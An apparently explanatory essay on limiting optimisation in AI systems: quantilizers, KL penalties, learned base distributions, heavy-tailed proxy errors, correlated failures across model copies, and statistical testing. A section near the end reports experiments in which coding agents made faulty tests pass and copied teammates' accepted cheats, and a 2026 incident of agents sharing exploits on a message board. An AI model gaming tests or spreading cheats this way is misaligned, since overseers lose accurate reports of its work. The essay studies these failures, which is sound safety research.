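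Robotics researchers sometimes use the word "guarantee" for something weaker. Ahmed and colleagues, who used a second controller to nudge a robot arm back into familiar positions, define an "execution guarantee". A robot has this guarantee within a region if it achieves its own best-known success rate there. An arm whose best-known success rate is 86 per cent can therefore meet the definition and still fail about one time in seven.

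## Staying close to human behaviour while optimising

A pure imitator usually performs no better than its demonstrators, and its owners will often want something better. One compromise is to give the system a goal but keep its behaviour close to what people would do. It can then outperform most people, but some human errors may become more frequent. How much more frequent depends on how the designers measure closeness.

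### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer places the simplest limit on optimisation. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes how it works. The system ranks possible actions by the proxy goal, best first, and goes down the list until the probabilities of people taking those actions add up to a chosen fraction q. It then chooses among them in the same proportions as people do, by dividing each human probability by q. The last action on the list gets only the remaining probability, and everything below it gets none.

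Suppose technicians must return a pump to service after maintenance, and the proxy goal is to do it quickly. The figures in this table are invented.

| How the job is done | Minutes | Technicians (%) | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 (%) | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, usual pace | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Full procedure, brisk pace | 25 | 39 | 90 | 0 |
| Full procedure, very efficient | 20 | 0.99 | 9.9 | 99 |
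| Final safety check skipped | 15 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

With q = 0.01, the system takes about 20 minutes on average, while the technicians take 28. But the system skips the safety check once in 100 jobs, compared with once in 10,000 for the technicians.

Carey lets the designer order tied actions arbitrarily, so the designer could put a dangerous action first, making it 1/q times as likely as it is in human behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a definition that shares the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to how often people take them. If all actions score equally on the goal, this version imitates people.

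MIRI presents quantilizing as a precise form of satisficing, which means looking for a good enough action instead of the best one. The usual objection to satisficing is that building a powerful maximiser might be a good enough way to reach the goal. A quantilizer is less likely to build one if people would hardly ever do so. A quantilizer meant to reduce cancer is also less likely to do it by making people die of something else first.

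### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let D(a) be the probability that people take action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the hidden cost of the action, meaning any harm that the proxy goal leaves out, and suppose that no action has a hidden benefit. The quantilizer's average hidden cost is

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a),

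which is 1/q times the average hidden cost of what people do.

This guarantee is only useful if the demonstrators' average hidden loss is low. Carey calls demonstrations "k-adequate" if that average is at most k. If the demonstrations are k-adequate and there are no hidden benefits, the quantilizer's average hidden loss is at most k/q. A teacher may leave a requirement out of the stated goal, but then has to demonstrate it properly.

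For example, if a skipped check causes £50,000 of damage on average, the technicians lose £5 per job, so k is £5. The limit for q = 0.01 is £500 per job, and the quantilizer in the table does lose £500. Using it makes sense only if getting the pump back eight minutes sooner is worth more than the extra £495.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy offers a better trade-off between the proxy score and this kind of guarantee. A strategy's amplification factor, t, is the largest ratio between the probability it gives an action and the probability that people take that action. The designers do not know which actions cause hidden harm, and if all of it comes from the action with the largest ratio, the strategy's expected harm is t times what people would cause. Among strategies with the same t, a quantilizer with q = 1/t gets the highest proxy score, because it gives the top-ranked actions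 t times their human probability until the total reaches one.

If a strategy takes an action that people never take, there is no limit on how much it can lose. Carey points out that this can happen with methods that maximise a weighted sum of the goal and resemblance to people. If such a method always picks one exact value from a continuous range, such as a valve position, the probability that a person would pick exactly that value is zero.

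Hidden benefits weaken the guarantee because they can mask hidden losses in people's average. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to b, Carey's limit on the average loss becomes

k/q + (1 − q)b/q.

If technicians sometimes tighten loose bolts, a hidden benefit worth up to £10 per job, the limit for q = 0.01 rises from £500 to £1,490. If hidden benefits have no ceiling, only exact imitation is guaranteed a limit. This may matter in practice, because pilots and air traffic controllers sometimes prevent accidents in ways that no simple goal would reward, and a quantilizer that favours speed might stop preventing them.

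Carey proves that if hidden losses have a known maximum and hidden benefits do not, either full optimisation or pure imitation has a better guarantee than quantilizing. Which of the two is best depends on how large the maximum loss is.

### Human error rates in the guarantee

If people make an error with probability e, a quantilizer makes it with probability at most e/q. The table applies this bound to error rates in the range engineers have measured.

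| Human error rate | Limit for q = 0.1 | Limit for q = 0.01 | Limit for q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Vacuous |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Vacuous | Vacuous |

People make an error in about one in 10,000 simple actions at best, under ideal conditions, and typically misdiagnose a fault about one time in 100. So even a fairly mild quantilizer, with q = 0.01, gives no useful guarantee against an ordinary misdiagnosis. If the human error rate is e and the owner can accept an error rate of at most r, q must be at least e/r. For example, if people err once in 1,000 times and the owner can accept one error in 200, q must be at least 0.2.

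The error rate reaches the limit only if the error scores well on the proxy goal. Closing breaker B does nothing towards the goal of closing A, so it ranks near the bottom and a quantilizer would avoid it. If an error is unrelated to the score, its rate stays about the same. Swapping two figures doesn't change how fast a chemist works, so a quantilizer that ranks chemists' work by speed would probably swap figures about as often as the chemists do.

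Skipping a safety check saves time, so optimising for speed makes skipped checks more likely. The tanker driver who left without disconnecting his hose, for example, got away sooner by missing that step. In the German plant records, workers skipped a step in a frequently performed sequence about once in 1,000 times. If skipping it always put the job among the fastest 1%, a quantilizer optimising for speed with q = 0.01 would skip the step in about one job in ten.

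Violations are a particular problem because people usually commit them to save time or effort. If most railway workers already cut corners to finish on time, the guarantee sets no useful limit for any q below a half. Engineers have measured slips much better than violations, so error rates are least certain for violations, which a quantilizer is most likely to multiply.

### A maximiser with a few bits of choice

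The simplest way to approximate a quantilizer is best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n samples from an imitator and keeping the one that scores best. Choosing one of 100 samples takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information. One objection is therefore that a quantilizer is just a maximiser whose output is restricted to a few bits. If so, anyone who doubts that restricting a superintelligent system's output would make it safe should doubt quantilizers for the same reason.

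The objection is strongest if the base distribution consists of random strategies. A strategy that takes n bits to describe then turns up about once in 2ⁿ tries, so a quantilizer with q a little below 2⁻ⁿ can find the best of these strategies, as a maximiser restricted to n bits would. A q of about one in a billion corresponds to 30 bits, and a short instruction to build something dangerous might fit into 30 bits.

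If the base distribution is human behaviour, however, the 6.6 bits only select among things people would have done anyway. The equivalence also holds only up to a constant number of bits, which could easily exceed 6.6. Still, the objection is correct that the safety comes from the base distribution and is lost when q is small.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about quantilizing language models. Each extra bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed, so 20 bits would take about a million. The selected outputs are also ones the model rarely produces. If the goal is brilliant biology, the best output may come from the model imitating an exceptional biologist or a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimisers when the training data are safe and the task needs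 little selection, not to make imitators safer.

Carey's theorem does not require an upper limit on an action's hidden cost, although another commenter stated that the guarantee disappears without one. A single action can have an arbitrarily high cost as long as the average cost of people's actions is small. The theorem does require an upper limit on hidden benefits.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, each with a proxy goal that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot has to travel forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the true goal was that score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers.

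| Task | Human recordings | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaned forwards and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Trapped the ball, where it could bounce indefinitely |

To make a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recordings by the proxy and trained a network to copy only the top fraction, q. Carey tested q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

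The quantilizers did better on the true goal than the optimisers in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem applied only in Video Pinball, because the bumper trick could only lower the true score.

Small samples may be part of the explanation. The top 1 per cent of the recordings is about 38 in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, and four recordings are very few to train a network on. The guarantee also applies to an ideal quantilizer, and Carey's networks only approximated one. The experiments are evidence that copying the better demonstrations is safer than maximising a bad proxy, but plain imitation is also safer than maximising a bad proxy. They are weak evidence that quantilizing improves on imitation, and they did not measure rare errors.

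### Three measures of closeness

If people cause an event one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in 10,000. Best-of-100 sampling has almost exactly the same limit, because it can cause the event only if at least one of the 100 samples contains it, which has probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰.

Developers of language models have more often used KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of capping the ratio itself. Suppose that a system raises an event's probability from p to x. The smallest divergence that allows this comes from multiplying the probability of every action that causes the event by x/p, and that of every other action by (1 − x)/(1 − p). The divergence is then

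x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

For p = 10⁻⁶ and x = 0.095, the first term is 0.095 × ln 95,000 = 1.09 and the second is 0.905 × ln 0.905 = −0.09. They add up to 1.00, so a limit of one nat allows a one-in-a-million event to happen about 9.5 per cent of the time.

One nat is a tighter KL limit than best-of-100 sampling needs. The divergence of best-of-n sampling from its base is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. A limit of 3.6 nats would permit best-of-100 sampling, but it would also permit a system that causes the event 30 per cent of the time, 3,000 times as often as best-of-100 sampling could.

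| Human probability | Quantilizer with q = 0.01, or best of 100 | KL limit of 1 nat | KL limit of 3.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 | 22% | 62% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million | 5.9% | 20% |

If people become a million times less likely to cause an event, the quantilizer's limit on the event's probability also falls by a factor of a million. With a KL limit of one nat, the highest possible probability falls only from 22 to 5.9 per cent, so more careful demonstrators would do little to improve the KL guarantee.

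Capping the amplification factor also limits KL divergence to at most the logarithm of the cap, but a small KL divergence still allows a large amplification factor. These are worst cases, and a KL divergence of one nat may come from many harmless improvements. Optimisation would favour concentrating all of the divergence on the rare event only if that event scored very well on the proxy goal.

### KL penalties in practice

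Developers often penalise KL divergence by subtracting β times its value from the system's score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best response to this penalty, which is to multiply the base probability of each output by exp(R/β), where R is the output's reward, and then rescale the results to add up to one.

Suppose skipping a check earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and people skip the check once in a million times. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the system skips the check in 2 per cent of cases. Halving the penalty to β = 0.05 raises the multiplier to e²⁰, and the system then skips the check 99.8 per cent of the time. If rewards have a known maximum and minimum, the penalty caps the amplification factor, but the cap may be enormous.

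Choosing the strength of the penalty is difficult even when the goal is good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a model can improve much only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty also permits large deviations. In its analysis, these deviations make the best answers less likely, and the penalty counteracts them strongly only after most of the damage is done.

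*ARMOR* (2026) reports tests on language models. The usual penalty discourages outputs that the reference model would rarely produce, but not the loss of good outputs that it would have produced. A very strong penalty discouraged all changes alike. The reference was the model's own best version so far, because penalising departures from the original base model made performance deteriorate quickly. This choice makes sense for performance, but it weakens any link with human behaviour. If an error could become ten times as common before each change of reference, then after three changes it could be 1,000 times as common as it is in people.

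A penalty can also be too strict in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) describes reference models that become overconfident far from their training data. For example, suppose the reference model and the new system each draw a valve setting from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the averages of the two curves differ by 0.1, the divergence is 0.1²/(2 × 0.01²) = 50 nats. The penalty would force the system towards the reference model's setting even if that setting was bad.

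### When the base distribution is learned

Every limit so far is relative to the system's base distribution, which in practice is a trained imitator rather than the people it imitates. Suppose people disable an alarm in one order in a million, but the imitator would do so in one in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then disable it in as many as one order in ten. If the base distribution were the people's actual behaviour, the limit would be one in 10,000.

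In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that KL limits have the same problem. Suppose people would never disable the alarm, but the imitator gives a small probability to disabling it. The imitator may still be very close to people by the measure used in training. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from people, because it sometimes does something they never do.

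The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives simpler models more weight. Each model has a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then pursues the proxy goal as well as possible. The records cannot rule out the twin because the event is not in them. If describing the event and the switch takes Δ extra bits, the twins keep at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. After the event, the optimiser can act as the twins do while adding at most 0.7Δ nats in total to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it runs. If Δ is 30 bits, the limit is about 21 nats.

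Collecting more human data hardly helps. Each record removes some events from those that have never happened, but simple ones remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

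They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward depended on how positive another program rated the student's replies. Mixtral generated those replies and also served as the base distribution. A fixed penalty was hard to tune: it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a good strategy or so strong that the agent never improved. The researchers therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of up to 256 tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes).

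The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was safer than risking a negative reply. They used most of their allowed divergence from Mixtral to start this pattern. After that, further silence was likely under Mixtral too, so continuing added little divergence. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more silent turns into the conversation. In comparisons of the transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated plain Mixtral better than the 10-nat agents 85 per cent of the time and the 20-nat agents 89 per cent of the time.

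If an agent always does something that has probability p under the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is ln(1/p), so 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing to a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agents were further from people than from the imitator, as the theory predicts. Longer conversations with the same total divergence budget had at least as large a share of silent replies, which suggests that a low average divergence per token gives little assurance that an agent will behave like a person.

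The experiment is small, and Mixtral is far weaker than current models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal imitator in the theorem is unrealistic and that their agents were too weak to show the full failure. They also could not test the part of the argument that relies on behaviour being simple because it scores well, since the agents' silence scored well but was simple for other reasons.

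One proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of human behaviour assigns to it. As long as the true model remains plausible, the imitator is therefore no more likely than a person to take any given action. Any limit on how far the optimised system can move from this base then keeps it at least as close to human behaviour.

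In the earlier breaker example, the plausible models estimated the operators' error rate at between 0.0005 and 0.004. With an amplification factor of 100, the error rate after optimisation is at most 5 per cent if the base imitator uses the lowest estimate, and at most 40 per cent if it uses the highest. But nobody knows how to build an imitator that uses the lowest estimate at a practical scale, and the optimiser could still amplify errors that the demonstrators do make.

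### Goals with occasional enormous errors

A KL limit can fail even if the base distribution is perfect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a proxy score equal to the true value of an output plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential, a system can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no divergence from its base and no gain in true value.

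For example, suppose that one output in t³ has an error greater than t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A system that produces them 1 per cent of the time raises its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from human behaviour of about 0.15 nats. A system that produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of an error greater than t were e⁻ᵗ instead, producing errors above 1,000 in 1 per cent of outputs would mean a divergence of about 10 nats.

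Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that choose at random among outputs above a threshold score, as quantilizers do. If the errors are sufficiently heavy-tailed and independent of true value, raising the threshold eventually brings no true benefit, because nearly all the highest scores come from errors. The 1/q limit on hidden harm still holds for each q, but lowering q, which raises the threshold, would add risk without making the system more useful.

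If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit, as long as there is no limit to how valuable outputs can be. To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that score a language model's answers. They used each to score 30,000 random sequences, and one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. Using the best of these 1 per cent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

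So these reward models do not seem to have the problem, but Kwa and colleagues think future ones might, since many real-world quantities are heavy-tailed. They also doubt that errors are independent of true value, and note that training may not find the bad solutions even where they exist. Capping the reward prevents the extreme case, but it can create another bad proxy. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

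### Newer ways to stay close

Total variation distance is an alternative to KL divergence, but not an improvement. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser limited by it raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy. A limit of 0.01 would let the system raise the probability of such an action about one percentage point above the human level, even if people never take it.

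*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends chi-squared divergence, which averages the square of (ratio − 1) over what people do and so penalises large ratios more heavily than KL divergence does. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats. By our calculation, a chi-squared limit of 99 would allow a one-in-a-million event to happen 1 per cent of the time, while a KL limit of 4.6 nats would allow it 38 per cent of the time. The quantilizer itself allows it 0.01 per cent of the time.

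They also measure how far the system diverges from people in the situations it reaches, not just in its actions. A worker who opens one wrong valve may do everything else normally, so their actions hardly differ from usual, but the depot could be flooded with fuel for the rest of the day. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model, comparing situations gave better results on the true goal in every case. Comparing actions was hard to tune in some tests, because it either failed to stop the system from exploiting the proxy or left the system little room to improve.

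The theory assumes that the correlation r between the proxy and the true goal under human behaviour is known. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, the penalty strength should be σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy. This is zero for a perfect correlation and 0.44σ for a correlation of 0.9.

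Rare disasters make the correlation hard to estimate. Suppose the proxy is perfect except that it ignores a disaster that people cause one time in a million, with a loss of 1,000σ. The true correlation is about 0.71, so the penalty should be 0.71σ. But 10,000 human records would probably contain no disaster, in which case the estimated correlation would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, also cap the ratio, but use data to choose the cap. The owner first states how much risk is acceptable. The method then reweights records of a safe system to estimate how often a more heavily optimised version would break the rules. It starts with a low cap and raises it only while the estimated risk, plus a margin for what the records might have missed, stays acceptable. The system enforces the cap by generating possible actions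 and rejecting some of them, so it doesn't need retraining.

The guarantee holds for a finite number of records, but controlling very rare errors requires a great many. If 10,000 records contain no violation, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, and a cap of 100 would then allow a rate of up to 3 per cent. In one test on designing biological molecules, moderate caution even improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on unusable designs.

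Another approach uses several base distributions in case one of them is unsafe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that combines several models and produces an output only if they overlap enough. The method's risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even if nobody knows which ones those are.

Suppose five imitators each learn from a different crew. One crew falsifies a fifth of its inspection sheets, while the others falsify one in 1,000. Picking an imitator at random would give a false sheet about 4 per cent of the time, but the median of the five rates is still one in 1,000. The median only illustrates the idea behind the method, which draws its outputs differently and sometimes returns no answer. If all five crews skip the same safety check, however, all five imitators will skip it too.

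## Many actions, many copies and the limits of testing

Most of the limits discussed so far apply to one action or one run. A deployed system may take billions of actions across thousands of copies of the same program, and its owners have to judge in advance whether that is safe.

### From one action to a whole deployment

The earlier formula for a task with several steps also applies to a whole deployment. If N independent actions each have a small error probability p, the chance of at least one error is close to 1 − e^(−Np). People's lowest error rate for simple actions is about one in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one error is 63 per cent over 10,000 actions and more than 99 per cent over 50,000. A system that errs once in a million actions but takes a billion actions a day will make about 1,000 errors a day.

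Twenty million human workers who each took 50 such actions a day would also make 1,000 errors a day between them. But at 220 working days a year, each worker would average one error about every 90 years, so most would retire without making one. Each error would also happen in a different place, where different colleagues and machinery could catch it.

Suppose a country has 10,000 fuel depots, and the person in charge of each leaves a certain valve open on one night in 10,000. On average, one depot has an open valve each night, and ten or more would have one on the same night about once in 25,000 years. Now suppose copies of one imitator run all the depots with the same error rate, and the error comes from a flaw they share, such as mishandling an unusual date. All the depots would then have an open valve on the same night once in 10,000 nights, or about every 27 years.

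Both cases average one open valve a night. Bad nights are rarer with the shared flaw, since separate people leave at least one valve open on 63 per cent of nights. But fire services that can deal with one burning depot cannot deal with thousands. Managers can also learn from small accidents and warn the other depots, whereas the copies' first accident would happen everywhere at once.

### Quantilizing steps or whole plans

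Optimisation adds a second problem with long sequences. A quantilizer makes any single choice at most 1/q times as likely as it is for people. If it quantilizes each of T successive choices separately, the factors multiply, so a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely.

Suppose that returning a pump to service takes ten steps. At each step, independently of the others, one technician in ten takes a shortcut that is harmless by itself. If someone takes the shortcut at all ten steps, the pump runs with no protection. Technicians would do this once in 10 billion jobs, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that ranks the options at each step by speed would do it on every job. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper also shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where one choice follows another.

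The alternative is to treat the whole job as one choice and quantilize over complete plans. The factor then stays at 1/q, however many steps the job has. In the pump example, the chance of an unprotected pump is then at most one in a billion.

The whole-plan quantilizer gives up a good deal of performance for this safety. Technicians take one short cut per job on average, the whole-plan quantilizer takes about 2.8, and the step-by-step one takes all ten. The system would need to draw about 10 billion whole plans to find the one with ten short cuts. Each step also gets less optimisation as the job gets longer. With q = 0.01, the KL divergence for the whole plan is at most 4.6 nats. Over 1,000 steps, that averages less than 0.005 nats per step, so a long plan is close to pure imitation.

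The system also has to rank the plans before it acts. A plan for a day at the depot would have to specify a response to every gauge reading and telephone call, and to rank the plans, the system would need a model of the world good enough to predict how each one turns out.

When a plan ends, the system has to choose another. If it quantilizes a new plan every day for a year, it makes 365 choices. If the harm on each day depends only on that day's actions, the average harm adds up across days, and the average yearly total is still at most 1/q times what people would cause. If harm builds up over several days, the factors of 1/q multiply again.

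If harm depends only on the situation the system is in, the designers can compromise by capping how much more often the system reaches each situation than people do, and letting it choose freely within that cap. But they then need to know how often people reach the dangerous situations, which is hard to measure.

### When one error makes another more likely

Suppose one technician checks another's work, and each misses a certain fault once in 1,000 times. Multiplying the probabilities gives a one-in-a-million chance that both miss it. Swain and Guttmann (1980) warn against such results in the draft of the THERP handbook, *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and consider even one in 100,000 unbelievably low for two related human errors.

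They therefore sort the dependence between two tasks into five levels. Let k be the probability of an error in a task considered on its own. The table gives the probability of an error in the second task after an error in the first, with k = 0.001 for both tasks.

| Dependence | Formula | Second error after a first (%) | Both errors, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 5.1 | 51 |
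| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 14.4 | 144 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 50 | 500 |
| Complete | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Even low dependence makes the double error 51 times as common as it would be if the two technicians erred independently. Dependence also reduces the benefit of greater care. If training made both technicians ten times as reliable, double errors would become 100 times rarer with independence but only about ten times rarer with low, moderate or high dependence, because the chance of a second error after a first would stay near 5, 14 or 50 per cent respectively.

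The analyst has to judge which level of dependence applies. Swain and Guttmann advise a higher level for tasks that are close together in time or space, and for people with similar training, status and responsibilities. In one of their examples, someone checking their own tax return adds a column of figures again. Adding in the same order is likely to repeat any mistake, so the dependence is high. Adding from the bottom up lowers it, and waiting a day may remove it. But a person who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again the next day.

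Another example shows how one error can defeat several safeguards. A technician calibrates three devices with test equipment and sets the equipment up wrongly once in 100 times. When that happens, the first device seems to need adjusting, so the technician adjusts it. Swain and Guttmann judge that when the second device seems to need adjusting too, the technician will become suspicious nine times in ten, and otherwise will adjust it and the third. All three end up wrong once in 1,000 times, whereas three independent errors, each with a probability of one in 100, would coincide once in a million. If half the set-up errors are large and so easier to notice, the rate falls to about one in 2,000.

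The percentages behind the formulas never had a documented basis, as Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park rewrite the formulas as one,

(a + (100 − a)k)/100,

where a is the degree of dependence in per cent, and estimate a from students operating a simplified reactor simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, it ranges from 20 to 100 per cent, so THERP's 5 per cent for low dependence may be too small. The estimates are rough, because each rests on 12 to 16 students and one or two double failures. A pair in which nobody failed twice would have given zero, and the list contains no such pair, so it probably overstates the typical value.

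### Three copies and one flaw

By Swain and Guttmann's criteria, copies of one model are as similar as two workers could be, because their training was identical and they often receive the same input at the same moment. If they always take the action they rate most likely, they will in principle make the same choice whenever they receive the same input, which is complete dependence. Asking the same model again therefore tends to repeat an error rather than catch it.

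Copies that sample their answers at random will disagree sometimes, and engineers have a simple way of treating machines that share only some of their failures. Let e be the error probability of one copy, and β the share of its errors that come from a flaw common to all copies. With probability βe, all three copies err together. Otherwise each errs separately with probability (1 − β)e, and a majority vote fails if at least two of them do. The vote's error probability is roughly

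βe + 3(1 − β)²e².

The table gives the number of wrong votes per million.

| Error rate of one copy | No shared errors | 1% shared | 10% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 390 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 13 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Shared errors matter more as errors become rarer. If the copies err once in 100 times, sharing 1 per cent of their errors adds only about a third to the number of wrong votes. If they err once in 10,000 times, the same share multiplies the number of wrong votes by 34. Adding more copies cannot bring the vote's error rate below βe. The share may also rise as developers improve a system, since sharpening and voting remove the scattered errors and leave the shared ones.

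Nuclear engineers have a similar problem with earthquakes, which can break several pumps at once. An NRC report on seismic risk describes a method for estimating how likely several components are to fail together in an earthquake of a given size, and how far that estimate differs from one that assumes they fail independently. A faulty software update could also make many copies of a model fail together. So could a misleading input, since whatever misleads one copy will probably mislead the rest.

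### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Copies can also become dependent by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments in which AI agents wrote short programs. In most of the tasks, one of the visible tests contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write special code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

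In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In the second, agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. That is a degree of dependence of about 94 per cent on Yang and Park's scale, which is close to complete.

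If each agent cheated 7 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two teammates would both cheat in about 0.5 per cent of cases. If the second agent instead sees when the first has cheated and had the cheat accepted, both cheat in 6.6 per cent of cases, or 13 times as often.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well. Vaid suggests that agents copy because an "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows them a method that passes. A rejected cheat still shows them the method. Agents copied less when an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, but only if the warning came early. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat and 82 per cent copied one labelled "accepted".

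Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled programs of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12 per cent.

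The comparison of 44 with 2 per cent is weaker evidence of copying than the team experiments, because agents with cheating neighbours tend to be in networks where something else may also encourage cheating. The choice of problem clearly affects cheating, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, even though each network again contained a planted cheater. In the team experiments, Vaid changed only what the record showed, so task differences cannot explain the result.

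The results may not apply to every model or task. Four fifths of the agents were one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

A large network would probably include a first cheater without anyone planting one. In a separate experiment, 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. At that rate, 256 independent agents would include at least one cheater 96 per cent of the time, and about three on average. If cheating then spread to 30 per cent of the agents, as it did on the first problem, 77 would cheat. Multiplying the rate for agents working alone by the number of agents could therefore underestimate how many would cheat in a network.

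Something similar seems to have happened in a real incident in 2026, when OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly this behavior spread. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents there may have been unusually easy to influence.

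### What a clean record proves

An owner who cannot calculate a system's error rate can try to measure it. A system with error rate p gets through n independent trials without an error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This probability falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3 (ln 20). So n trials without an error show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n, but they cannot show at that confidence that it is any lower.

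Showing a rate below one in a billion therefore takes about 3 billion trials without an error. One error in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need 4.7 billion trials in total. Running many copies of an imitator shortens the test. At one action per second, 3 billion actions would take one copy 95 years but 1,000 copies 35 days.

The rule also applies to the people whose behaviour the system imitates, but nobody can run 1,000 copies of a person. A worker who handles 50 orders a day for 220 days a year would need more than 270,000 years to handle 3 billion orders. The largest count in the NRC's collection covers 40 million air traffic operations. Even if none had ended in a catastrophe, that would show only that the rate was below about one in 13 million. We know that Americans drive about 91 million miles per road death only because officials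 count road deaths across the whole country.

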